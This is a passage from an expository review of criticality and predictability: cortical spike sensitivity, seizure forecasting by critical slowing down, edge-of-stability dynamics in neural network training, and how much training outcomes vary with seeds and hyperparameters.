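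London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, measured this sensitivity in the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch signals from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. They calculated that such amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information in average firing rates. Carrying it in precise spike timing would require large, fast jumps in voltage, which they rarely saw.

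The figure of 28 can't be a branching ratio for total activity, because activity would then grow explosively. Inhibition presumably prevents nearly as many spikes as an extra spike causes. A single spike can then change which neurons fire without changing how many fire by much, which is compatible with a branching ratio slightly below 1.

Even so, rats can detect a train of 10 to 15 spikes that researchers trigger in a single cortical neuron, though slowly and unreliably, according to experiments described in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* (Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga, 2013). Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks*, call this highly surprising if only averages over large populations carry information. In their simulations, a simple readout achieved similar detection rates if it gave slightly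 more weight to certain neurons, a bias that training might produce.

A network this sensitive also has to avoid amplifying its own fluctuations into false signals. Vasquez and colleagues looked for a way to combine sensitivity with resistance to false signals in a model with 2,000 neurons. They compared networks with the same spread of connection numbers but different arrangements. When neurons with many inputs had few outputs and vice versa, the network tolerated stronger connections before its activity grew out of control, and it could be just as sensitive to stimulation. In a simple branching process, sensitivity and variability can only change together, but a real network can also adjust them through the arrangement of its connections.

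A chaotic network's responses can still reveal its input. In *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016) gave a chaotic network of spiking neurons the same input twice, adding one spike to one neuron the second time. The spike patterns soon differed across the whole network. The researchers then trained a decoder, a program that learns to identify the input from the spikes, on many responses to two very similar inputs. The decoder could easily tell the inputs apart using spike times accurate to tens of milliseconds, because some spikes occurred at nearly the same time in every trial.

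The result applies to inputs strong enough to stand out from the variability that chaos produces. In these simulations, each neuron received its own input, about as strong as the signals from the rest of the network, and chaos was the only source of noise.

Recordings from behaving animals suggest that some apparent noise comes from uncontrolled behavior. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the barrel cortex of mice touching objects with their whiskers (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*). More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if spikes occurred at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. These neurons are in the layer that receives much of the incoming sensory signal, so their precision may not extend to the rest of the cortex. Still,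 the result shows that sensitivity to an extra spike can coexist with very reliable responses to a strong, well-timed stimulus.

None of these experiments varied the distance from a critical point. In *Criticality enhances the multilevel reliability of stimulus responses in cortical neural networks*, Liang and Zhou (2022) varied this distance in a model of 2,500 neurons by changing how long the effect of inhibition lasts. They ran each version 100 times from different starting states and switched on a stronger, steady input after one second. They measured how much the average voltage and the spike counts varied between runs.

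| State of the network | Before the stimulus | Effect of the stimulus on variability |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical | Average voltage varies little, spike counts vary considerably | Little change in voltage, increase in spike counts |
| Critical | Both vary strongly | Decrease in both |
| Supercritical | Both vary, because the network oscillates with different timing | Decrease in voltage, increase in spike counts |

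The critical network was the only one in which the stimulus reduced both kinds of variability, a reduction that experimenters have often seen in real brains. Even after the stimulus, though, its responses could still vary more than those of the subcritical network. The drop in spike-count variability disappeared when Liang and Zhou excluded a few runs in which the network had been oscillating before the stimulus. With a noisy input, the stimulus no longer reduced variability. In this model, then, a clean, steady signal can partly suppress the fluctuations of a near-critical network, much as a rhythmic input can suppress chaos.

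The remaining variability may have structure that makes it partly predictable. In *Trial-by-trial variability in cortical responses exhibits scaling of spatial correlations*, Ribeiro, Jendrichovsky and colleagues (2024) measured responses in the visual and auditory cortex of mice and the frontal cortex of two monkeys. For each trial, they subtracted the average response of all the recorded neurons or electrodes and examined how the deviations were correlated across sites. Nearby sites deviated in similar ways, and the distance over which deviations were similar grew in proportion to the size of the area observed. In a simulated network, this distance grew almost linearly with the size of the observed area at the critical point, but leveled off when the network was above or below that point.

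Subtracting the average helps rule out shared input, which can produce the same growth without criticality. But it removes only input that reaches all the recorded sites equally, so input that affects some areas more than others could still contribute. Whatever the cause, recordings of a neuron's neighbors during a given trial could predict part of its deviation on that trial, so the deviation isn't independent noise.

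### Critical slowing down as a warning

Being near a critical point can also help forecasters, because it changes how a system recovers from disturbances. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by m and adds some noise. As m approaches 1, deviations take longer to fade, which researchers call critical slowing down. Two statistics reveal this slowing without any experiment. The correlation between successive measurements equals m. The variance equals the one-step noise variance divided by 1 − m², so it is 1.3 times the noise variance at m = 0.5, 5.3 times at m = 0.9 and 50 times at m = 0.99.

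This matters most when the critical point is a tipping point, beyond which the system's current steady state no longer exists and it jumps to another. *On brain stimulation in epilepsy* (2025) compares steady states to valleys. A disturbed system quickly returns to the bottom of a steep valley. As the valley becomes shallower, the system recovers more slowly and takes less force to push into the next valley. A rise in variance and correlation could therefore warn of a jump, even if nobody can forecast the system's exact path.

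The warning works only if the system approaches the tipping point gradually. A sudden, large disturbance can push it out of a fairly steep valley without any slowing beforehand.

### The record in forecasting seizures

Epileptic seizures are a natural test because many models describe their onset as a jump of this kind, but the evidence from ordinary recordings is mixed. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analyzed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients. They compared the four hours before each of 105 seizures with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see what chance would produce.

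About one in seven of the 1,647 recording sites showed a significant change, but in most cases the change pointed to faster recovery. Only two or three patients showed slowing, at 1–2% of their sites. Variance and correlation followed daily rhythms such as the sleep-wake cycle, and these rhythms could hide a weaker warning signal.

*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020) used much longer recordings, from 14 patients with implanted devices who had 2,871 seizures in total. Variance and correlation rose and fell in cycles of about a day or less and, in many cases, also in longer cycles that averaged 10.5 days. Seizures tended to occur at particular points in these cycles, usually while both measures were rising.

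They used these cycles, along with cycles in the rate of epileptic spikes (brief abnormal discharges between seizures), to label each moment as low, medium or high risk. In the more realistic of two tests, they trained the algorithm only on a patient's earlier seizures. On average, 77% of later seizures fell in high-risk periods, which took up 9% of the time. In the device's original trial, the figures were 58% and 25%, but that trial used less data and defined high risk differently. The 2025 study *Epileptiform Activity and Seizure Risk Follow Long-Term Non-Linear Attractor Dynamics* points out that most earlier work on such cycles smoothed the data with filters that need future measurements. Maturana and colleagues avoided this problem in their more realistic test.

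The forecasts are good, but they are weaker evidence that seizures follow critical slowing down. Maturana and colleagues believe that the long cycles contributed most to the improvement, and an algorithm can use a cycle whatever its cause. In four patients, most seizures occurred while variance and correlation were falling. *Critical dynamics and interictal epileptiform discharge* (Kashyap, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared five measures of seizure risk in 23 patients and found a 24-hour cycle in all five, so some of the forecasting ability may reflect the time of day. However, seizures were more closely tied to the cycles in variance than to those in the rate of epileptic discharges, the traditional marker.

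The difference in timescale may explain part of the disagreement. Comparing the last four hours with the rest of a recording that lasts days could easily miss a rise in risk over a week.

### Probing instead of watching

Passive recordings show critical slowing down only indirectly, because the disturbances acting on the brain are unknown. Researchers can instead deliver a small electrical or light pulse and measure the response, which should grow larger and last longer as the brain approaches a seizure.

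*The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures* (Lepeu, van Maren and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mice, using drugs to make the brain more or less excitable. A classifier trained to recognize low, normal or high excitability was right 83% of the time using a quarter of a second of recording after a pulse, and 76% of the time using several statistics from four seconds of passive recording. With a single statistic such as variance, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Because the drugs set the level of excitability, these results are stronger evidence for the theory than a correlation with naturally occurring seizures would be.

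In *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*, Laiou, Kraljevic and colleagues (2025) tried the method in eight patients, who received a pair of pulses every five minutes for about a day. They scored forecasts as the share of seizures preceded by a warning minus the share of time spent under warning. The score was 0.74 with stimulation and 0.54 without it. When they excluded future information, which was possible for five patients, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.34.

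The analysis included only one seizure per patient, so the first difference comes from about two additional seizures. The researchers also tried several time windows, and the successful one began four seconds after a pulse. Most windows covering the first second, when the direct response occurs, did no better than chance. The result needs to be confirmed in patients whose data were not used to choose the window.

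In *Perturbation-induced responses improved seizure forecasting in epileptic rats*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stimulated six rats for about two months, during which the animals averaged more than 1,600 spontaneous seizures each. They used a classifier to tell whether a response came from the half hour before a seizure or from more than an hour before one. Responses drifted over the weeks, so they trained the classifier on each tenth of the recording and tested it on the next. In most of these periods, it ranked a randomly chosen pre-seizure response above a randomly chosen response from the other group more than 90% of the time. A classifier that used passive recordings from the same animals did no better than chance.

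Probing also carries a risk, because test pulses disturb the brain. Chang and colleagues found no link between the timing of their pulses and the seizures. But Lepeu and colleagues also gave mice a drug dose high enough to cause a seizure and sent a pulse every 8 to 12 seconds as it took effect. In the last four minutes, responses were 54% larger than normal, and 6 of the 18 seizures began with a test pulse. A device that relies on probing would therefore have to weaken or stop its pulses once the responses start to grow.

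## The edge of stability in gradient descent

Training a neural network also repeats one rule many times, and this process has its own critical point. Each step slightly changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training data. Gradient descent, the basic method, calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then subtracts that slope times the learning rate, r, from the weight. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot, and a small displacement of the weights grows instead of shrinking.

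### Where the threshold comes from

Take a single weight x and the loss ½sx², which is lowest at x = 0. The constant s is the curvature, or second derivative. The slope at x is sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

next x = x − r × sx = (1 − rs) x.

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − rs.

| rs | Factor per step | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 1 | 0 | Disappears in one step |
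| 1.5 | −0.5 | Halves and changes sign |
| 2 | −1 | Changes sign and keeps its size forever |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | Changes sign and grows by 20% |

The critical curvature is 2/r, where r is the learning rate. Above it, the factor that multiplies the error at each step is below −1, so the error grows and jumps from one side of the minimum to the other. In a branching process, the corresponding factor passes 1 at the critical point.

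With many weights, the loss curves more in some directions than in others. On a quadratic loss, the error in each main direction of curvature evolves separately, so stability depends on the largest curvature, called the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2, and both errors shrink. At 0.11, the threshold is 18.2, which is below the sharpness. After 20 steps, the error in the high-curvature direction is 38 times its original size, while the error in the low-curvature direction has fallen to 10% of its original size.

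The threshold also depends on the method. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. When that fraction is 90%, the most common form of momentum raises the threshold to 3.8/r, while a variant called Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 1.36/r.

### Sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there

A real network's loss isn't quadratic, and its curvature changes as the weights change. The textbook advice is to choose a learning rate r low enough to keep the sharpness below 2/r throughout training. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent usually works well without meeting this condition.

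They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 small photographs, using all of them at every step. At a very low learning rate, the sharpness rose almost continuously, which they call progressive sharpening. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose until it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as in the quadratic example, and after about 215 steps the oscillation was large enough to make the loss jump. But training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, despite many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. They saw the same pattern in many architectures and tasks and named it the edge of stability.

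In another run, cutting the learning rate by a third at step 6,000 raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at 300. The learning rate had been limiting the sharpness, so engineers can control a network's sharpness by changing the learning rate.

Staying below the threshold is possible but slow, taking 3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one comparison. For a standard image classifier trained in infinitesimally small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228, so a stable learning rate would need to be below 0.0009.

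Cohen and colleagues found less progressive sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, but they did not know why it happens. Lee and Lee (2026) found in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* that it also depends on the learning rate. They trained the same image classifier with ten optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) at learning rates from one ten-millionth upward. After they corrected for how strongly each optimizer amplifies a steady gradient, the results for all ten nearly coincided at low and medium learning rates. At low rates the final sharpness was below its starting value, and progressive sharpening appeared only at higher rates. This is probably partly because every run had 200,000 steps, so runs with tiny learning rates covered only the beginning of the path.

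At the highest learning rates, the sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant that depended on the optimizer. The sharpness is easier to predict at the edge than below it, because at the edge the prediction requires only the optimizer and the learning rate. Below the edge it also requires the network's architecture, since each architecture produced a different curve.

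### How training recovers from the instability

The smallest network that recovers in this way has two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output equals the input, so the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives zero loss. These pairs form a curved valley, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². The curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), where the valley is narrower.

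Farid ran this example with a learning rate of 0.95, for which the threshold is 2.11, and started near (1.6, 0.4), where the curvature is about 2.7. The first steps overshot the valley floor, and the loss rose tenfold in two steps. But the weights also moved along the valley to a wider part with a curvature of 2.01, where the loss settled.

The weights move toward the wider part of the valley because, at a given distance from the valley floor, the loss is lower there. If x is the distance from the floor, v the position along it, and s(v) the curvature at that position, the loss is ½ s(v) x², and its slope in the v direction is ½ x² s′(v). Gradient descent moves against this slope, and therefore toward lower curvature. The effect is proportional to x², so it goes from negligible to strong as the oscillations grow. It comes from the third-order term of the loss, which a quadratic approximation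 omits by treating s as constant.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this third-order effect is a general property of gradient descent. In a large network, progressive sharpening keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so the process repeats. They describe it with two variables. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/r. Then, approximately,

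next x = −(1 + ry) x

next y = y + r (α − ½βx²).

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, which measures how steeply the sharpness changes with the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and one cycle goes as follows:

1. The displacement x is tiny, and the sharpness rises by a constant amount, rα, at each step.
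2. The sharpness passes 200, and the oscillation starts to grow. At a sharpness of 210 the factor is −1.1, which enlarges x about 2.6 times in ten steps.
3. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the third-order effect outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
4. The sharpness drops below 200, and the oscillation shrinks. At 190 the factor is −0.9. When x is small enough, the sharpness begins to rise again.

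Damian and colleagues point out that these equations can be rewritten as a standard predator-prey model, in which the populations rise and fall in repeating cycles. A smaller initial oscillation produces a larger cycle because the sharpness has more time to rise before the oscillation is strong enough to stop it. But the size of the cycle depends only weakly on the initial oscillation, and they describe the dynamics as far from chaotic.

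This is feedback control, as with the simulated neurons, but no one designed a controller. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function with the same behavior and used it to explain why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/r. Damian and colleagues assume in their equations that only one direction is above the threshold, but large networks often have several.

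### Period doubling and chaos in a double well

Self-stabilization requires a direction that leads to a flatter part of the valley. With a single weight there is no such direction, and a learning rate above the threshold has different effects. Farid illustrates them with the loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has two minima, at u = 1 and u = −1, separated by a hump. The slope is u³ − u, so one step gives

next u = u + r (u − u³).

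The curvature at both minima is 2, so they lose stability at a learning rate of 1.

| Learning rate | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | u settles at a minimum |
| 1 to about 1.24 | u alternates between two values |
| From about 1.24 | u repeats a cycle of four values, then eight (near 1.29) |
| From about 1.31 | No cycle of up to 64 steps |
| From about 1.6 | u moves chaotically and hops between the two wells |

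At a learning rate of 1.05, for example, u alternates between 0.87 and 1.09, and the loss alternates between 0.014 and 0.009 instead of falling to zero. At a higher learning rate, this cycle becomes unstable in the same way as the minimum did, with deviations that change sign on each pass through the cycle and grow. Physicists call this sequence period doubling, a common route to chaos.

At a learning rate of exactly 2, we can work out the chaos by hand. If we write u as √2 × cos θ, each step triples the angle θ and reverses the sign of u. Errors in the angle also triple at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, or about 1.1. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only six steps. Predictions of the trajectory fail almost at once, but the long-run averages can be predicted exactly as 0 for u and 1/8 for the loss. Above a learning rate of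 2, u goes off to infinity from almost any starting point.

Large networks don't necessarily go through this sequence as the learning rate increases, because they can move to regions with lower curvature. In the double well, both minima have the same curvature, so gradient descent can't move to a flatter one.

### Predicting the average path

When several directions are at the threshold at once, their oscillations affect one another. The exact path of the weights is then complex and often chaotic, according to Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They derived an equation, which they call the central flow, for the path averaged over the oscillations instead of trying to predict the exact path.

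The derivation is simplest with one oscillating direction. The displacement x averages zero over time, so the part of the gradient that pushes the weights back and forth cancels out. The third-order effect depends on x², which never averages to zero. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights w change at the rate

−r × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness).

Since the sharpness stays at 2/r, the increase from progressive sharpening, rα per step, must equal the decrease from the oscillation, ½rσ²β. Therefore σ² = 2α/β, and finding it requires no other detail of the oscillation. This is also the value of x² at which the third-order effect begins to lower the sharpness in the two-variable equations. With several oscillating directions, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, and a similar balance condition determines it uniquely.

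Cohen and colleagues tested the equation by training networks and solving the central flow from the same starting weights. One network was a vision transformer, which classifies images, trained at a learning rate of 0.01. Its first direction reached the threshold around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. They measured the central flow's accuracy by the distance between its weights and the network's actual weights. This distance stayed small throughout, while the distance to an ordinary gradient flow, which ignores the oscillations, kept growing. The central flow also closely predicted the smoothed loss curve and, during a period when three directions were oscillating, the variance in each direction, even though the oscillations looked erratic. They found similar agreement in several other architectures. They show this agreement as curves for individual runs and give no overall percentage.

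The equation also explains why the loss rises and falls. The oscillating weights are usually partway up the valley walls, which adds an average of ½ × (2/r) × σ² = σ²/r to the loss on the valley floor. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001, the added loss is 0.01. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow itself never increases, so the measured loss can rise briefly while training still makes steady progress.

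These experiments are the main evidence that training can be predictable on average while its individual steps are not. The central flow starts from the network's actual weights and takes more computing than the training run it describes, so using it as a forecast doesn't save computation. In these runs, the oscillations affect the long-term path almost entirely through their variance. This finding does not settle whether two runs with slightly different starting weights end up with the same network.

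The central flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates. Large spikes in the loss can make it inaccurate, and small errors in the predicted variance can accumulate over a long run. Both problems seem more common with cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models. The derivation is also informal, although Farid reports that Berthier has since obtained the same equation with a standard method for systems with several timescales.

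### Adaptive optimizers and random batches

Engineers usually train large networks with adaptive optimizers, which divide the learning rate by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for two of them, RMSProp and a simplified version of it. In the simplified version, oscillations reduce the instability by lowering the sharpness, as before, and also by enlarging the gradients, which reduces the step size. On average, the step size settles at 2 divided by the current sharpness, the largest stable value.

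In this optimizer, the learning rate therefore determines how strongly the oscillations push the sharpness down once training is at the edge, rather than directly setting the step size. A higher learning rate often slows progress at first and then speeds it up, because it leads the weights into flatter regions where larger steps are stable.

In practice, each step also uses a small random batch of the training data, so the measured curvature varies from step to step. For a single weight, this multiplies the average squared error by

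(1 − r × mean of s)² + r² × variance of s.

Suppose rs averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The factor is then 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, so errors grow even though the average curvature is well below 2/r. Sharpness alone no longer determines whether training is stable. This fits Cohen and colleagues' 2021 observation that sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value when gradient descent uses random batches.

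### Tests in language models

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on pretraining, the first and longest phase of training a language model. The study analyzed over 3,000 saved checkpoints from more than 100 runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Most runs used AdamW, a common adaptive optimizer.

One way to test whether a model is at the edge of stability is to replace the loss at each checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and simulate further training at a range of learning rates. The model is at the edge if the simulation becomes unstable at about the learning rate actually in use. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

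They first had to remove another source of instability. The loss curves downward in some directions, which makes gradient descent on the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate, though real training doesn't. After the early phase of training, this negative curvature was at most about a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature.

The edge of stability was common but not universal:

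- Lowering the learning rate could take training away from the edge. After some cuts it later returned, as in the 2021 experiment, but after sufficiently large ones it stayed away for the rest of the run.
- With batches below a certain size, the simulations stayed stable at every learning rate tested once the early phase was over. The critical batch size differed between datasets and tended to be higher where large batches also trained the model well.
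- At very high learning rates, training went far past the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate averaged only about a tenth of the actual one. These models ended with a higher loss.

The last result means that crossing the threshold does not have to make training collapse.

Muon, an optimizer that has recently become popular for language models, keeps the directions in each weight matrix's gradient but makes them all equally large. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version without the usual momentum in models of up to 1 billion parameters. In the one-weight quadratic example, when rs = 2, a step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step, and errors neither grow nor shrink. With Muon, these effects did not coincide. A measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still leveled off near its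 threshold, but the point at which a step leaves the loss unchanged came earlier, and successive steps were far from exact reversals.

Chen and colleagues also increased the learning rate partway through training in models with 22 million and 130 million parameters. This could raise the loss at first but lead to a lower final loss, so the immediate effect of the change was not a reliable guide to its eventual effect.

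A 2026 study by Kalra and colleagues found progressive sharpening and similar edge-of-stability behavior in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW. The strongest current models are probably much larger, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Farid examined a much smaller model in more detail, training a single-block transformer on artificial sequences with all the data at every step, at 56 learning rates and from three starting points. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times the threshold, with a median of 1.07. In 26 of these runs, Farid also calculated the largest curvatures at successive steps. The curvature was above the threshold in two to six directions at every step, and the direction of largest curvature was typically almost at right angles to the one at the next step. The two-variable equations for self-stabilization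 don't cover this case.

The average curvature in the direction the weights moved was within 0.2% of 2/r. If the gradient has length G and the curvature along the step is c, the slope lowers the loss by rG² and the curvature raises it by ½r²G²c, so the two effects cancel when c = 2/r. The loss was changing very little overall, so the average curvature along the steps had to be close to 2/r. A sharpness somewhat above 2/r therefore doesn't by itself show that training is about to diverge.

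The exact path was at most weakly chaotic. The gap between nearby paths grew by no more than 1.9% every two steps, a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.009 per step. At that rate, knowing the weights a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 730 steps. The loss alternated almost perfectly from step to step at low learning rates and became less regular at higher ones.

### Sharpness and the outputs of a finished network

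Training at the edge of stability does not show that the finished network's outputs are near-critical, because the stability threshold depends on the learning rate, which no longer applies once training stops.

Two networks can respond identically to every input but be on opposite sides of the edge of stability. The two-weight network computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (2, 0.5), so a small change in the input changes the output by the same amount in both cases. However, the sharpness is 2 at the first pair of weights and 4.25 at the second. At a learning rate of 0.6 the threshold is about 3.3, so training would be stable at the first pair and unstable at the second.

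Many language models are also trained with a learning rate that falls toward the end, and results from Cai and colleagues suggest that some of them finish well away from the edge of stability. To find out how sensitive a finished model is, researchers have to change its input and measure how its output changes.

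## How small changes alter the outcome of a training run

Before training a network, a developer chooses its architecture, its data and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and a number called the seed usually determines both. The developer may want to predict whether training will work at all, which network it will produce, how accurate that network will be and how it will behave. Some of these are much easier to predict than others.

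### The boundary between training and divergence

On a quadratic loss, training starts to diverge at a single learning rate, 2 divided by the sharpness. In a real network, the boundary can be far more intricate. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped it for a network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights, using a separate learning rate for each of the two layers. Sohl-Dickstein trained the network at every point on a grid of these two rates, always with the same starting weights and data, and recorded whether the loss diverged. Sohl-Dickstein then made about 50 maps this way, each zooming in on the boundary by another factor of two.

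This boundary is a fractal. It kept showing new detail as it was magnified over more than ten orders of magnitude, whereas a smooth curve would have looked straighter. The boundary was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches and one with a single training example.

A fractal's dimension, D, measures how intricate it is. If we cover the map with small squares and then halve their side length, the number of squares the boundary passes through grows by a factor of 2^D. D is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a boundary that fills the map. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's estimates of D ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

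The boundary's dimension, D, determines how much extra precision improves a forecast. If a developer can set the learning rates only to within some error, the outcome is uncertain for every setting closer to the boundary than that error. The number of these settings shrinks in proportion to the error raised to the power 2 − D.

| Dimension of the boundary | Share of doubtful settings left after a 1,000-fold gain in precision |
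|---|---|
| 1 (smooth curve) | 0.1% |
| 1.17 | 0.3% |
| 1.55 (Sohl-Dickstein's random batches) | 4.5% |
| 1.98 | 87% |

Liu (2024) found in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* that a single weight is enough to produce such a boundary. With the loss x², the boundary is a single point, a learning rate of 1. Liu added ripples, making the loss x² + h cos(2πx/p), where h is their height and p the distance between them. A tiny change in the learning rate then moves the weight to a slightly different place on a ripple, where the slope, and therefore the next step, may be quite different. With h = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the boundary had a dimension of 0.996, close to the maximum of 1 for a set of points on a line.

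For the boundary to become fractal, the ripples must be steep enough to make the loss curve downward somewhere. The loss has curvature 2 − h(2π/p)² cos(2πx/p), which first reaches zero when h/p² is 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. Liu found that the boundary became fractal close to this value. The losses of real networks also curve downward in places, so they meet this necessary condition.

Torkamandi looked for the same pattern in a small transformer with 95,973 weights that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The experiment varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else. The fractal dimensions ranged from 1.54 to 1.98. But Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its loss had settled below 40% of its initial value, so runs that only learned slowly or erratically counted as failures. If the final loss varies irregularly around that cutoff,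 the map will look like random speckle, which has a dimension of 2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outcomes are irregular near the border, but weaker evidence of a fractal boundary between stable and divergent training.

Both maps also contain large regions where every run succeeds, so developers can easily predict the outcome there. Sohl-Dickstein adds that parts of the boundary are not fractal, for example where the first layer's learning rate is so low that only the last layer learns. However, the best hyperparameters are typically close to the boundary.

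### One changed weight at the start

A successful training run can still end in many different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. To compare the results, they mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If the loss rises between the two networks, they lie in different valleys of the loss landscape, and the height of the rise is called the barrier.

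Changing one weight before training was enough to cause a large barrier. The same kinds of change caused much smaller barriers when the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights had any effect.

Two networks can also differ only in the order of their hidden units. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units, but the barriers stayed as high as before, so the networks probably learned different functions.

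The researchers call this the butterfly effect, but the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, as it would in a chaotic system. It followed almost the same course whether the initial change was small or large. The horizon formula therefore doesn't apply, and a developer can't extend the forecast by setting the starting weights more precisely. Summers and Dinneen had already found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that flipping a single bit in the starting weights produced as much variation between runs as changing every source of randomness.

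In ordinary training, the order of the examples also varies. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested the effect of this variation in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network to a given step, copied it, and trained the copies to the end with different data orders and random alterations of the images. They considered the network stable from that step if mixing the copies' final weights raised the error by less than 2 percentage points.

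| Network | Images | Share of training after which it was stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies of the four larger networks separated at the start of training, mixtures of their weights did no better than random guessing. Frankle and colleagues also gave the late copies of two networks a full-length training run, and they were just as stable, so having less time to drift apart doesn't explain the late copies' stability. A developer who saves a copy after the stable point can rerun the rest of training and expect to end up in the same valley, though not with exactly the same weights.

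Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) starts far beyond this point and is usually much more stable. But more pretraining doesn't always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pretraining was the least stable.

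### Different networks with nearly the same accuracy

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) examined whether these differences matter for accuracy by training the same small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

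Most of this variation comes from the limited number of test images. Jordan split the images in half and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

The networks did make different mistakes, but they made them almost independently of one another. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two are independent, 21.97% of the runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Now let e_i be the share of runs that misclassify image i. With n images and independent errors, the variance of the accuracy is

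(1/n²) × (sum of e_i (1 − e_i) over all images).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the measured 0.149. From the small difference, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points between runs. Training is therefore another process in which trajectory prediction fails and statistical prediction works very well. A new network's overall accuracy is almost certain in advance, even though nobody can predict which images it will get wrong.

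Jordan found two exceptions. The first was unstable fine-tuning. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each model, the estimated variation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for the larger one. The second was test data that differed from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs but, for reasons Jordan did not know, by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

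### Does the sensitivity come from the edge of stability?

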